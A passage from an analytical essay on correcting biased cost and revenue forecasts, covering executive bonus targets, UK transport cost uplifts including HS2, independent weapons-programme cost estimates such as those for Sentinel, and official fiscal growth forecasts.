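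The average effect on pay seems small. When guidance was one standard deviation more pessimistic, the bonus relative to its target was about 0.1 standard deviations higher. Guidance before a meeting was typically only 0.2 standard deviations more pessimistic, which would raise the bonus by about 0.02 standard deviations if the relationship is proportional. Some executives presumably gain much more and others nothing.

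Boards still did poorly as reviewers. They had replaced executives' forecasts with analysts' forecasts, but executives could influence the analysts. The analysts didn't correct for the executives' motive to talk forecasts down. They responded to guidance issued just before a bonus meeting about as strongly as to any other guidance, although under the theory of informed readers they should have trusted it less. The boards didn't correct for it either. Seo and co-authors cite a study by Kim and Yang (2012), which found that companies tend to set earnings targets below the analysts' forecasts. A board that suspected its executives of talking those forecasts down would have set the targets higher.

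The pessimism was stronger at companies whose shareholders actively monitored them. Seo and co-authors suggest that boards under scrutiny rely more on outside benchmarks because these are easier to defend, which gives executives more reason to influence the benchmarks.

Boards can't easily detect the problem from results. Bennett and colleagues found that far more companies narrowly beat their targets than narrowly miss them, especially when the bonus depends on a single goal. Executives who are close to a target seem to raise earnings by the last few cents needed to reach it. A close match therefore doesn't show that the target was right, as with the company whose net income always met the plan. The performance of comparable companies is harder for an executive to influence, and some boards already use it to set targets.

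## Transport projects: adding a fixed percentage to cost estimates

Reference class forecasting uses the costs of finished railways and roads to correct estimates for new ones. The reviewer sets aside the details of the new project, looks up how far similar projects overran their estimates, and adds a matching percentage, called an uplift. Promoters can't change what finished projects cost, so these costs are a firmer benchmark than the results of similar companies that boards use to judge executives.

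Britain's Department for Transport introduced the method in 2004 with Flyvbjerg's *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004). It later commissioned Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020), which draws on many more projects.

### Working out an uplift

A planner who wants to correct an estimate takes four steps.

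1. Collect finished projects of the same type. The group has to be large enough for statistics but similar enough for a fair comparison. Flyvbjerg normally wanted at least 10 projects, while Oxford Global Projects considers fewer than 20 too few.
2. For each one, divide the final cost by the estimate at approval and subtract one, with both figures in the same year's prices. Then plot the overruns from smallest to largest.
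3. Choose an acceptable risk of overrunning. A sponsor who accepts a one-in-five risk finds the overrun that four-fifths of past projects did not exceed.
4. Add that percentage to the new estimate.

Oxford Global Projects gives the example of a railway with a base estimate of £250 million before any allowance for risk. Half of past rail projects overran by 19% or less, so a sponsor who accepts an even chance of overspending adds £47.5 million and budgets £297.5 million. Four-fifths overran by 60% or less, so a sponsor who accepts a one-in-five chance adds £150 million and budgets £400 million.

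The consultancy then adds 4% or 10% of the base estimate for unexpected inflation, which brings the two budgets to £307.5 million and £425 million. Each of the two allowances in the larger budget is enough four times in five. Together they will be enough more often than that, unless unexpected inflation and construction overruns tend to happen together.

A sponsor with many rail projects can run short of money by adding the median overrun, 19%, to each estimate, because a few very large overruns pull the average up to 30%. Flyvbjerg thought that the median, which gives each project an even chance of overrunning, suited such sponsors because savings on some projects could pay for overruns on others. But adding 19% to each of ten of these £250 million railways gives a total budget of £2.975 billion, and they would cost £3.25 billion if they overran by the average. *Peer Review Optimism Bias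 Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021), the official review of the 2020 figures, therefore recommended setting contingencies by the mean. Even 30% may be too low, because Oxford Global Projects left out the highest and lowest 5% of overruns when calculating it.

### What the 2020 figures measure

| | 2004 guidance | 2020 update |
|---|---|---|
| Rail projects (British) | 46 (3) | 355 (18) |
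| Rail uplift, even chance of overrun | 40% | 19% |
| Rail uplift, one-in-five chance | 57% | 60% |
| Road projects (British) | 172 (128) | 977 (202) |
| Road uplift, even chance of overrun | 15% | 16% |
| Road uplift, one-in-five chance | 32% | 47% |
| Starting point | Budget, contingency unknown | Base estimate, no contingency |

The median rail overrun fell by more than half between the two editions, probably because the mix of projects changed, so the fall doesn't show that rail forecasts improved. In 2004 Flyvbjerg didn't know how much contingency the original budgets contained, whereas Oxford Global Projects removed it from the estimates, which by itself should make overruns look larger. The rail cost data end in 2011, so they can't show whether the 2004 guidance changed much.

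The figures for early estimates need more caution. British promoters present a strategic outline case, then an outline case, then a full business case. For rail, the uplift that leaves a one-in-five risk is 121% at the first stage, 77% at the second and 60% at the third, so the first two figures are 61 and 17 percentage points above the last. The differences are exactly the same for roads, for bridges and tunnels, for buildings and for rolling stock. Five separate sets of records would be very unlikely to produce this, so the consultancy probably applied the same adjustments to all of them.

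This also weakens what Oxford Global Projects presents as a new finding, that the median overrun stays the same as planning advances and only the extreme overruns shrink. De Reyck and two of his fellow reviewers expected the median to change, based on their earlier work on British rail projects. The reviewers also noticed that some figures for different stages in the accompanying spreadsheet matched to 13 decimal places.

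The 2020 overruns are measured from estimates without contingency, so they do not show how often projects exceeded their budgets. If a road has a base estimate of £100 million and £20 million of contingency, and it ends up costing £120 million, it has kept to its budget but is recorded as a 20% overrun. The Department for Transport also warned, in a note on its rail figures, that an optimism bias of 20% doesn't mean that costs were underforecast by 20%. To find out whether projects keep to corrected budgets, researchers have to compare final costs with estimates that already include the correction.

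### Whether corrected budgets held

Line 2 of Edinburgh's tram was one of the first projects assessed with this method. According to Flyvbjerg's 2006 article, the promoter expected it to cost about £320 million, which was a base estimate of £255 million plus a 25% allowance for risk. Reviewers from the engineering firm Arup replaced that allowance with the 2004 rail uplifts. This raised the estimate to £357 million for an even chance of overrunning, or £400 million for a one-in-five chance. The tram that opened in 2014 cost about £776 million.

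These figures cover somewhat different projects. The city combined Line 2 with part of another route, then shortened the combined line as costs rose. The £776 million includes about a decade of inflation, as well as trams and underground works for the stretch that the city had postponed. But the project was also badly run. The city's delivery company signed the main contract before the designs were complete and before contractors had moved the pipes and cables under the streets, then spent years disputing who should pay for changes. A public inquiry under Lord Hardie put much of the blame on that company in 2023. These complications make it impossible to tell how far the uplift fell short, but a final cost of nearly twice the cautious estimate is hardly a success for the method.

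Network Rail, the company that runs Britain's rail network, has records on far more projects. *Optimism Bias Study*, by De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, used a sample of 2,050 of them. Network Rail typically added 60% to its base estimate when it first defined a project, and 40% at the next stage, when it studied feasibility. On average, final costs were only 3% above the first estimate with the addition included, and 17% above the second.

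It may seem odd that the later estimate did worse, since planners knew more by then. Some arithmetic suggests why:

$$1.60 \times 1.03 \approx 1.65 \qquad\qquad 1.40 \times 1.17 \approx 1.64$$

Final costs were about 64% above the base estimate at both stages. Network Rail had reduced the allowance by 20 percentage points between the two stages, although its base estimates had become no more accurate.

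This is the best evidence that an uplift can bring estimates close to final costs on average. It is weaker evidence about individual projects, because large errors in both directions can cancel out. Renewals of existing track and equipment cost 28% more than the corrected feasibility estimate, while improvements and extensions matched it. The projects were also small. Oxford Global Projects looked at 5,294 Network Rail projects, mostly maintenance and improvement work, and found a median size of £650,000. Some managers may also have spent the allowance because they had it, which would make the corrected estimate look more accurate than it was.

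The government now expects High Speed 2 (HS2), the railway under construction between London and Birmingham, to cost between £87.7 billion and £102.7 billion, in a mixture of price bases, according to the National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026). Excluding inflation, that is £35.9 billion to £37.2 billion more than the 2020 estimate for this part of the line, an increase of over 100% at the low end of the range. The National Audit Office attributes the increase mainly to changes in scope, underestimation and inefficient delivery.

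One project can't refute a method that expects one in five to exceed even the cautious budget. But HS2 does illustrate a limit of the 60% uplift, which reflects how often rail projects exceed that budget but not by how much. A government with hundreds of small schemes can absorb large overruns on a few of them, but it has no other projects of HS2's size to offset an overrun there.

HS2's cost estimates may never have included a full uplift, in which case the project can't show whether one works. An LSE blog post argues that officials consistently set HS2's uplifts too low, reasoning that they had already identified the relevant risks.

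HS2 also shows how a low estimate can help a promoter even after it proves wrong, because by then construction may be so far along that stopping looks wasteful. The Department for Transport has calculated that an appraisal using the current cost when work began in 2020 would have shown a return of only 30p to 40p of benefits for each pound spent, which counts as poor value. Yet in May 2026 it put the return on finishing the line at between £1.50 and £6.40 for each further pound. That calculation follows Treasury rules, which leave out money already spent and take account of what cancellation would cost. By March 2026 the government had spent £46.8 billion, including money for a second phase that it later cancelled.

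The new figures come from HS2 Ltd, the public company building the line. Heidi Alexander, the transport secretary, accepted them in her *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament* (2026). An independent panel checked the work, but the National Audit Office still considers the figures highly uncertain. HS2 Ltd aims to have a firmer estimate by spring 2027.

### How promoters can get round an uplift

The reviewer first has to decide which past projects resemble the new one. The 2004 guidance grouped guided buses that run on wheels with roads, and those that run on tracks with rail. With a one-in-five risk of overrun, a £100 million scheme would have a budget of £132 million if classed as a road and £157 million if classed as rail. Flyvbjerg warned that discretion over such choices lets optimism back into the estimates. The uplift also depends on which countries the past projects come from. For the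 same risk, the 2020 figure is 47% for roads worldwide but 37% for British roads. Oxford Global Projects had good statistical reasons to recommend the British figure for British roads, but a promoter would have wanted the lower figure anyway. The Department for Transport publishes the uplift curves in its *TAG* workbook for promoters to use, so they can easily see how each choice would change the budget.

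A promoter may find it simpler to lower the base estimate. With a 60% uplift, submitting £200 million instead of £250 million lowers the corrected estimate from £400 million to £320 million, a cut of £1.60 for each pound left out. As with any fixed correction, honest promoters suffer most, because a town that submits the full cost of its tram looks more expensive than a rival that leaves some out, and is more likely to lose the funding. TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017) reports a similar worry from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, which warned that such large allowances distort comparisons between projects.

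A promoter may also argue that the project has already dealt with its risks and needs a smaller uplift. Flyvbjerg accepted that this could be true, and that a full uplift would then count the same risks twice. But he wanted hard evidence, such as a higher cost per mile than on earlier projects. A reviewer needs to know a lot about the project to judge that evidence, and by then has done much of the work needed for a second estimate.

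The department's own guidance left a lot of room for this argument. When De Reyck and colleagues reviewed the new uplifts in January 2021, the guidance recommended adding only 4% to rail estimates at the full business case, while the average overrun in the new data was 30%. The reviewers attributed this gap to the 4% being applied to a different starting point. By that stage the project team has usually done a risk assessment, in which estimators give a range for each cost and a computer simulates the total, normally producing a higher figure than the base estimate.

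For the £250 million railway, a 30% uplift gives £325 million. A 4% uplift gives the same result only if the risk assessment has already raised the estimate to £312.5 million, so most of the correction depends on people who want the project approved. Network Rail's final costs were still 18% above the average from risk assessments made when planners were choosing between options, and 4% above the average from those made at detailed design. De Reyck and colleagues thought that estimators may have made their ranges too narrow. They still favoured replacing uplifts with better risk assessments in the later stages, because a good assessment uses information about the project that a fixed percentage leaves out.

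Once the government has approved a project, its managers can spend the allowance, so De Reyck and colleagues advised against adding uplifts to a project's own budget. They would use the higher figure to check whether the project is still worth building, and keep the extra money in a central reserve for many projects. Flyvbjerg preferred to make local authorities pay part of any overrun. An uplift can't make anyone build efficiently, and inefficient delivery was one of the main reasons for the cost increase on HS2. HS2 Ltd is now renegotiating contracts so that it may pay contractors more if they finish early and efficiently.

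### Optimism or lying

How much promoters would exploit these weaknesses depends on why they underestimate costs. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?* (2002), Flyvbjerg and two colleagues concluded that the best explanation was strategic misrepresentation, by which they meant lying.

The evidence Flyvbjerg's team gathered for the 2004 guidance is more mixed. They interviewed 13 officials, planners, project managers and consultants in British transport. Several said that local authorities "play the game" by keeping budgets low until a scheme wins approval. One planner said planners often know the real cost but find it hard to tell councillors who fear losing national funding. Yet most interviewees blamed routine more than intent to cheat. One project manager first said that people intentionally made projects look as good as possible, then corrected himself and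 said it wasn't very deliberate. He thought everybody knew they were competing for money and nobody had paid much attention to costs.

The interviews also suggest that the reviewers had a stake in approving projects. The government had promised around 25 new tram lines by 2010, and the Department for Transport had to deliver them and also check their cost estimates. A senior consultant said that the department's economists were tougher on proposals than its policy staff, who wanted to see projects built. No major local scheme had ever lost its funding over rising costs after passing the business case. Consultants advised local authorities on their projects and also audited appraisals for the department. Thirteen interviews can't show how common this was, and Flyvbjerg's team called the findings preliminary.

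In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked the idea that cost overruns are explained by forecasters lying. They argued that you can't infer what forecasters intended from a pattern of overruns. They also objected to measuring overruns from the decision to build. Projects often change a great deal between that decision and the signing of contracts, so a town that adds two stations to a planned rail line in that period will appear to have underestimated the cost of the original line. Overruns are usually much smaller when measured from the contract.

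Flyvbjerg and co-authors replied the same year in *Five things you should know about cost overrun*. They defended measuring overruns from the estimate at the decision to build, because politicians act on that estimate. They accepted that scope changes and difficult ground push costs up, but regarded these as immediate causes. These problems recur across projects, so in their view the root cause is that planners keep failing to allow for them.

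Flyvbjerg has the better argument about where to start measuring overruns, at least for setting budgets. De Reyck and colleagues agree that planners should allow for possible scope changes unless the project goes back for approval. But Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui are right that we can't infer motives from overruns alone.

Whether planners underestimate costs out of sincere optimism or to win approval makes little difference to the size of the first uplift, which is based on past underestimates whatever their cause. The reason matters more once the uplift is in use. Optimistic planners will probably go on making similar errors, so the uplift will keep working, but planners who lower estimates to win approval have good reason to lower them further once they know the percentage.

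### Who checked the method

Oxford Global Projects promotes reference class forecasting, the method whose figures it updated, and built its database partly from Flyvbjerg's. Its 2020 report calls the method best practice, based largely on its own 2019 review of other people's studies. That review did include some unfavourable results. In a Saudi study, a different statistical model predicted costs better, and a study of 65 projects at a chemical company found the method of limited use there.

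Some of the favourable evidence is weaker than it sounds. According to the review, the method increased the chance that British offshore wind farms would finish on time and on budget. But the studies behind this claim recommended larger budgets and longer schedules, and any project is more likely to stay within a larger budget.

A study of 420 Turkish building projects is more convincing. Bayram and Al-Jibouri calculated uplifts from three-quarters of the projects and tested them on the rest. The uplifts made cost forecasts more accurate, so past errors can predict errors on projects left out of the calculation. But the promoters had made their estimates before anyone calculated an uplift, so the study doesn't show what happens when promoters know one is coming.

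De Reyck and colleagues judged the consultancy's analysis rigorous and its recommendations plausible, but they couldn't repeat the calculations because the data were confidential. Three of the four reviewers had also written the Network Rail study, whose uplifts Oxford Global Projects recommended keeping for small rail projects. They were therefore not completely independent, although that doesn't make their judgement wrong.

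Their most important request was to compare the method's predictions with the actual costs of projects since 2004. They also suggested testing the uplifts on projects left out of the calculation, as the Turkish study had done. By then Britain had used the method for more than 16 years, long enough for many road schemes to go from approval to opening. The 2020 report does not compare predictions with actual costs, although this would be the most direct test of whether uplifts still work once promoters expect them.

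## Weapons programmes: a second cost estimate

Unlike a fixed uplift, a second estimate takes account of the details of a new project. People outside the project team study the design and work out what it should cost. The United States has required an independent estimate for its largest weapons programmes since 1983, and Britain's Ministry of Defence has a service that checks its project teams' figures.

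### Why a low estimate pays

A low cost estimate helps a military service compete with the other services for money and justify a new weapon against cheaper alternatives. Before anyone had made an independent estimate for Sentinel, the American nuclear missile due to replace Minuteman III, the Air Force argued that building it would cost about as much as keeping the old missiles for 50 years. *Price Tag Rising for Planned ICBMs* (Reif, 2016) reports that the research institute RAND had concluded in 2014 that a new missile would very likely cost almost twice, and perhaps three times, as much as gradually upgrading the old one.

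The contractor gains too, because a programme that looks cheap is more likely to go ahead. It may lose little if the estimate is too low, since the government often pays for extra costs during development and by then may have no other supplier. Boeing left the Sentinel competition in 2019, so Northrop Grumman was the only bidder when it won a $13.3 billion contract in 2020.

If competition for money encourages low estimates, overruns should be worse among programmes that began when money was short. The Department of Defense's *Performance of Defense Acquisition System 2015* reports that unit costs grew by about 30% on programmes that began under tight budgets and by about 10% on the others. The department said it had not yet worked out why. Low estimates are one explanation, but a government short of money may also buy fewer weapons each year, which raises the cost of each one.

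Cancellation becomes harder once work begins. The government would lose what it has spent, contractors would lay off staff, and the old weapon would be several years older. When Sentinel's overrun became public in January 2024, the Air Force said that "Sentinel will be funded" before the Pentagon had finished the review that was supposed to decide the matter. The Federation of American Scientists' *“Critical” Overrun of Sentinel ICBM Program Demands Government Transparency* argues that a low early figure, which the Air Force knew came from incomplete data, had helped make the programme hard to cancel. The federation is a critic of the missile, but the Air Force's own vice chief of staff said that none of the extra cost would fall within roughly the next five years of budgets, so the officials who kept the programme going did not yet have to say what they would cut to pay for it.

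### The Pentagon's independent estimators

The Pentagon set up a central group of cost estimators in 1972, and by the early 1990s the group had sole responsibility for the independent estimates. The Department of Defense (2023) told Congress that the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 strengthened the legal basis for this work by establishing the office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE). According to slides by CAPE, a later act required the office to make or approve an estimate for every major programme, regardless of who has the authority to approve the programme.

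"Independent" in the law means outside the control of the service that is buying the weapon. CAPE is still part of the Pentagon. The official who approves a programme must consider CAPE's estimate but can base the programme's funding on a different one.

In 2023 the House of Representatives voted to abolish CAPE and give its work to other offices (Congressional Research Service, 2023), but the office survived. In July 2026, guidance in the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* still required CAPE to make or approve estimates before a programme passes its main decision points. However, Congress had changed much of the procurement system in its defence act for 2026, and the guidance may not yet reflect those changes.

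It is less clear how many estimators CAPE has lost, if any. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reports that the Pentagon as a whole hired about 59,500 fewer civilians in 2025 than in recent years. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also cut the civilian staff of the separate office that oversees weapons testing from 118 to 30, according to CBS News. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle.

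### How accurate the independent estimates were

In *The Accuracy of Independent Estimates of the Procurement Costs of Major Systems* (2005), McNicol, Tyson and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which works for the Pentagon, reported what they believed was the first direct test of independent estimates. They began with 63 programmes that the Pentagon had approved for full development between 1985 and 1998, but could find both estimates and the other records they needed for only 25.

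The researchers called an estimate acceptable if the later cost was within 25% of it. At the time, officials normally discussed cost only when the independent estimate was more than 10% above the service's, so the researchers treated programmes with a gap that large separately.

| | Independent estimate no more than 10% higher | Independent estimate over 10% higher |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes | 17 | 8 |
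| Service's estimate: too low / acceptable / too high | 2 / 14 / 1 | 6 / 1 / 1 |
| Independent estimate: too low / acceptable / too high | 2 / 14 / 1 | 2 / 4 / 2 |

The estimators warned eight times that a service's estimate was too low and were right six times, but that count depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. The researchers could calculate the errors for only four of the eight programmes. The independent estimate was closer to the later cost in two of these and the service's was closer in the other two, but the independent estimate missed by roughly 25% or more in all of them. For the other four programmes, one of which never finished development, the researchers credited the estimators with correctly identifying a major weakness in the service's figure.

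McNicol and colleagues also used judgement in rating the 17 programmes on which the estimates roughly agreed. Six of these overran by more than 25%, but they blamed four of the overruns mainly on causes other than the estimates, which they still rated acceptable. Counting all six, 35% of the programmes had large overruns, compared with 29% of the 138 in a wider Pentagon database. The sample is too small for this difference to mean much, but there is no sign that agreement between the estimates made a large overrun less likely.

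One reason may be that both sides worked from the same assumptions. Independent estimators can question the price of labour or how quickly a factory will improve, but they work from the design and schedule they are given. McNicol and colleagues say estimators generally aren't equipped to do their own engineering analysis. If the design won't work, both estimates will be too low.

The 10% rule also gave services a simple way to avoid an argument. A service that expected an independent estimate of $10 billion could submit $9.1 billion, and normally nobody would raise the difference. Breaking Defense's *New ICBMs Could Cost Way Above $85B* reports that in 2016 CAPE's director, Jamie Morin, said service estimates had often been 7% or 8% below CAPE's but by then were typically 2% or 3% below. Some gaps were still much larger. Bloomberg's *Air Force Nuclear Cruise Missiles Seen Costing About $29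 Billion* (2021) reports that in 2021 CAPE expected a nuclear cruise missile to cost $16.2 billion to develop and buy, 14% more than the Air Force's estimate of $14.2 billion.

A smaller gap between the two estimates may mean that CAPE has made the services more realistic. Since the early 1990s, some of the central estimators' most useful work has been persuading services to change their figures before the formal review, which a comparison of final estimates doesn't show. But two groups that discuss their estimates for months may also come to share the same mistakes.

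### When the weapon changes

Comparing an estimate with the final cost is difficult because governments rarely buy exactly what they first planned. Suppose a service plans to buy 200 missiles for $2 billion, then buys only 100, for $1.4 billion. Total spending is 30% below the estimate, but the cost per missile has risen by 40%. Neither figure is a fair test of the estimate, which was for 200 missiles. Factories get more efficient with practice, so the second hundred might have cost only $1 billion. The full order would then have cost $2.4 billion, 20% more than the estimate.

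Pentagon analysts work out what the number of weapons originally planned would have cost. They also try to remove the cost of improvements that the military service chose to add, while keeping the cost of changes that an unrealistic estimate made necessary. The two can be hard to tell apart. A service that runs short of money can drop a feature to stay within its budget, which makes a bad estimate look accurate.

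On these adjusted figures, procurement costs grew by an average of 30% on 15 programmes from the early 1970s, before independent estimates could have much effect. Average growth fell to 16% for programmes approved between 1974 and 1992, though McNicol and colleagues caution that the review process as a whole may have contributed more to the fall than the estimates themselves. For programmes approved from 1993 to 1997, just after the Pentagon enlarged its group of estimators, average growth was 18%, and the share of programmes with growth of at least 30% doubled from 19% to 38%. Officials enforced realistic estimates less strictly in those years, so the larger group may have achieved little without their support.

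It is harder to tell whether overruns fell after the 2009 law. The Pentagon may keep buying a weapon for more than ten years after development ends, so many programmes that began under the law have no final cost yet. Defence budgets also tightened soon after 2009, and programmes that begin under tight budgets tend to overrun more. A simple comparison of programmes before and after the law therefore could not separate the law's effect from that of tighter budgets.

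### Sentinel

The Air Force published an estimate of $62.3 billion for Sentinel in 2015. The next year, CAPE produced a low estimate of $85 billion and a high one that could exceed $140 billion, according to Arms Control Today's *New ICBM Replacement Cost Revealed* (2017). CAPE rarely gives two figures, but did so here because it had little recent data on missiles of this kind. It used the same older data as the Air Force and added records from the Navy's Trident missile and from missile interceptors.

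Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief procurement official, approved the programme at $85 billion. Reif's source said that Kendall's decision memo left out the higher figure. The next year Kendall said that he would be "delighted" if the cost fell below $85 billion but that he did not expect it to (*New ICBM Cost May Rise Further*, Arms Control Today, 2017).

In 2020 the Pentagon approved full development, and in July 2024 CAPE put the cost of a simplified version at $140.9 billion in 2020 prices. CAPE's high estimate from 2016 was almost the same number, but it included decades of expected inflation, so the two are not directly comparable. The table puts all the estimates in roughly 2020 prices, assuming 2% annual inflation from 2016 to 2020 and that the Air Force's figure included the same share of future inflation as CAPE's low one.

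| Estimate | As published | In 2020 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 2015 | $62.3 billion | about $48 billion |
| CAPE low, 2016 (approved) | $85 billion | about $66 billion |
| CAPE high, 2016 | about $140 billion | about $108 billion |
| Approved baseline, 2020 | – | about $78 billion |
| CAPE, 2024, simplified design | $140.9 billion | $141 billion |
| CAPE, 2024, original design | $160 billion | $160 billion |

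The figure for the original design comes from Arms Control Today's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*, and the 2020 baseline follows from the Pentagon's statement that $140.9 billion was an 81% increase. CAPE's low estimate was closer than the Air Force's, and its high estimate was closer still, though CAPE now expects the cost to exceed its high estimate by 30% to 50%. These comparisons are rough because the Air Force's 2015 figure covered 30 years and CAPE's may have covered a different period.

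The high estimate also came closer partly for the wrong reason. Morin said that it differed from the low one mainly because it assumed a faster rise in labour costs, but most of the later increase came from the launch sites and control centres. Procurement chief William LaPlante said in the Department of Defense's *DOD Press Briefing Announcing Sentinel ICBM Nunn-McCurdy Decision* (2024) that knowledge of the ground facilities in 2020 had been "insufficient in hindsight" for a high-quality estimate. CAPE had the same problem. Bloomberg's *U.S. ICBM to Replace 1970s Minuteman May Cost $111 Billion* (2020) reported that CAPE expected military construction to cost no more than $8.7 billion. The total estimate has since risen by about $63 billion, mostly because of the ground facilities, though some of their cost may fall under budget headings other than military construction.

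American law required the Pentagon to end the programme after a cost increase this large unless LaPlante certified that it was essential, had no adequate cheaper alternative and met three other conditions. He certified it, but withdrew its 2020 approval and ordered the Air Force to restructure it.

Nobody knows yet which estimate will be closest to the final cost. The Pentagon said in 2024 that the increase was a projection and that none of it had occurred yet, and CAPE thought the true cost was equally likely to be above or below its figure. The design has changed again since then, and the Air Force now intends to build new silos instead of converting the old ones, as it had planned, according to The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos*. Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that the Air Force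 still had no new cost figures ready in September 2026.

### Wrong estimates and ignored ones

A programme may exceed its budget because the reviewer underestimated the cost, or because the reviewer made a good estimate and the decision-maker used a lower figure. Better data and earlier access to designs can improve the reviewer's estimate, but they don't ensure that decision-makers use it. An organisation could address this second problem by requiring decision-makers to publish both estimates and explain their choice. Sentinel has had both problems. Kendall left CAPE's higher figure out of his 2016 memo, and CAPE's own 2020 estimate was far below what it now expects.

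The size of an overrun doesn't show which problem occurred. Suppose a service estimates $10 billion, the independent estimators say $14 billion, and the programme exceeds its budget by 10%. If the budget was $10 billion, the final cost is $11 billion and the service was nearly right. If the budget was $14 billion, the final cost is $15.4 billion and the independent estimators were nearly right.

To judge the estimators, researchers therefore need to know which estimate the decision-maker adopted. McNicol and colleagues obtained the decision memos for 21 of their 25 programmes, but none recorded which estimate the procurement budget was based on. In two cases they had to rely on what the estimators' staff remembered. They concluded that officials had funded only one of the 25 programmes entirely on the independent estimate. The estimators had warned that the service's figure was too low for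 eight programmes, and officials funded five of those entirely on the service's figure.

The military services often object that a programme will spend a higher budget simply because it has the money, which makes the independent estimate self-fulfilling. McNicol and colleagues looked for evidence of this in only one case, the programme that received the full independent estimate. If the budget had been too generous, officials might have taken money back without reducing the programme, or added features without extra money. Neither happened, and the programme still cost 20% to 25% more than the independent estimate.

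Decision-makers can have good reasons to reject an independent estimate. Two of the eight warnings in the study were false alarms, and adopting those estimates would have tied up money that other programmes could have used. Decision-makers also sometimes reject an independent estimate in favour of a higher one. According to Morin, Kendall required the B-21 bomber to be funded at the Air Force's estimate, which was higher than CAPE's.

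A programme can also weaken a reviewer by withholding information. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which is independent of the Pentagon, estimated that a missile-defence system like the planned Golden Dome could cost more than $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, replied, "They're not estimating what we're building", according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Head Pushes Back on CBO Estimate*. He may be right, but his office had turned down repeated requests to brief the CBO on what it was building, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Declined To Brief CBO On Golden Dome*. CAPE is less independent of the Pentagon than the CBO, but it is better placed to get this kind of information.

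### Britain's Equipment Plan

Britain's Ministry of Defence sets out ten years of planned spending on weapons and their upkeep in its Equipment Plan. The ministry's Cost Assurance and Analysis Service checks the project teams' estimates. For one early review, the service made independent estimates for 40 major projects covering 67% of planned spending on new equipment, according to the ministry's *Update to Planning Round 2012* (2013). It adjusted the estimates for the remaining projects using past performance, much as an uplift does.

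The service repeatedly found the teams' figures too low. For the 2015 plan, it thought they might be understating financial risks by £5 billion, more than the ministry's £4.3 billion reserve, according to figures reproduced in PoliticsHome's *Major Projects Report 2015 and the Equipment Plan 2015 to 2025*. The National Audit Office's *The Equipment Plan 2016 to 2026* (2017) reports a possible understatement of £4.8 billion and a reserve of £5.3 billion. For the 2017 plan, the possible understatement was £3.2 billion and the reserve £6 billion (National Audit Office, 2018). The reserve could therefore cover the service's correction in the last two of these years, though it also had to cover other risks.

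The National Audit Office's *The Equipment Plan 2018 to 2028* (2018) lists the cost service's latest correction, £3 billion, among the risks that the ministry left out of the plan's £193.3 billion cost. The ministry had subtracted £9.5 billion for expected savings, including £2.2 billion with no detailed estimate to support it, and another £6.7 billion on the assumption that some projects would run late. These deductions came to more than five times the amount that the cost service wanted to add.

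The ministry also sometimes set aside its own forecasts. Forecast project costs exceeded the budget by £9.6 billion, but the 2017 plan left out that excess. More accurate forecasts from the project teams would not have solved that problem.

Shephard Media's *UK watchdog reveals $22 billion hole in military equipment plan* reports that the 2023 plan had forecast costs of £305.5 billion against a budget of £288.6 billion, a shortfall of £16.9 billion. The year before, there had been a surplus of £2.6 billion. This swing of £19.5 billion in one year is several times larger than any understatement the cost service reported between 2015 and 2018. But the shortfall doesn't prove that the service's earlier warnings were right, because the 2023 plan covered different years and many of its costs had changed.

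## Government budgets: moving the forecast to an independent body

Officials in charge of American and British weapons programmes could read an independent estimate and still budget on a lower figure. Some governments have given up that freedom for growth forecasts. People outside the finance ministry produce all or part of the forecast, and the government bases its budget on the result.

### How a growth forecast sets a spending limit

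Many governments follow a rule that limits the budget deficit, the amount by which spending exceeds revenue. Ministers apply the rule to future years, so someone has to forecast tax revenue. Tax revenue depends mainly on gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year.

Suppose GDP is £1,000 billion, the government collects 40% of it in tax, and a rule limits the deficit to 3% of GDP. The government can then plan to spend up to 43% of next year's forecast GDP. If the finance ministry forecasts growth of 1%, the limit is £434.3 billion. If it forecasts 3%, the limit is £442.9 billion, and ministers can spend another £8.6 billion without raising taxes. If they do and the economy grows by only 1%, the deficit will be 3.9% of GDP, and they can blame the overshoot on weak growth.

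The gain builds up over time. If the ministry's growth forecast is one point too high in each of four years, its GDP forecast for the fourth year is about 4% too high, which raises the spending limit by about 1.7% of GDP.

### Official forecasts in 33 countries

*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts from 33 countries with outcomes. Forecasts of the budget balance were too optimistic by an average of 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Growth forecasts over the same horizons were too high by an average of 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points. Each point of growth below forecast worsened the budget balance by about half a percent of GDP, close to the 0.43% in the example above.

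British and American budget forecasts three years ahead were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP. The two countries' actual deficits were roughly that size, so on average both governments kept forecasting that the deficit would disappear.

Some of this error probably doesn't come from the forecasters' stake in the result. Governments often spend more than they planned. Frankel's data also end in 2009, just after a financial crisis that few honest forecasters had predicted. He found more optimism when output was above its trend, but many of the booms in his data came shortly before the crash. Earlier studies he cites, with data ending around 2004, found that British forecasts were cautious.

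Finance ministries can also gain from pessimistic forecasts. Canada's government overestimated its deficits from 1994 to 2004, and Frankel suggests that it may have wanted to reduce the risk of missing its balanced-budget target. Ministers have a reason to forecast too pessimistically if voters will judge them by results, and too optimistically if they need room to spend now.

### Forecasts near the 3% limit

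Countries that use the euro have agreed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. Frankel and Schreger (2013) found in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* that before the financial crisis, euro-area governments' two-year-ahead forecasts put the deficit above 3% only once. From 1999 to 2007, euro countries broke the limit more often than the other countries in the study, although they were less likely to forecast that they would.

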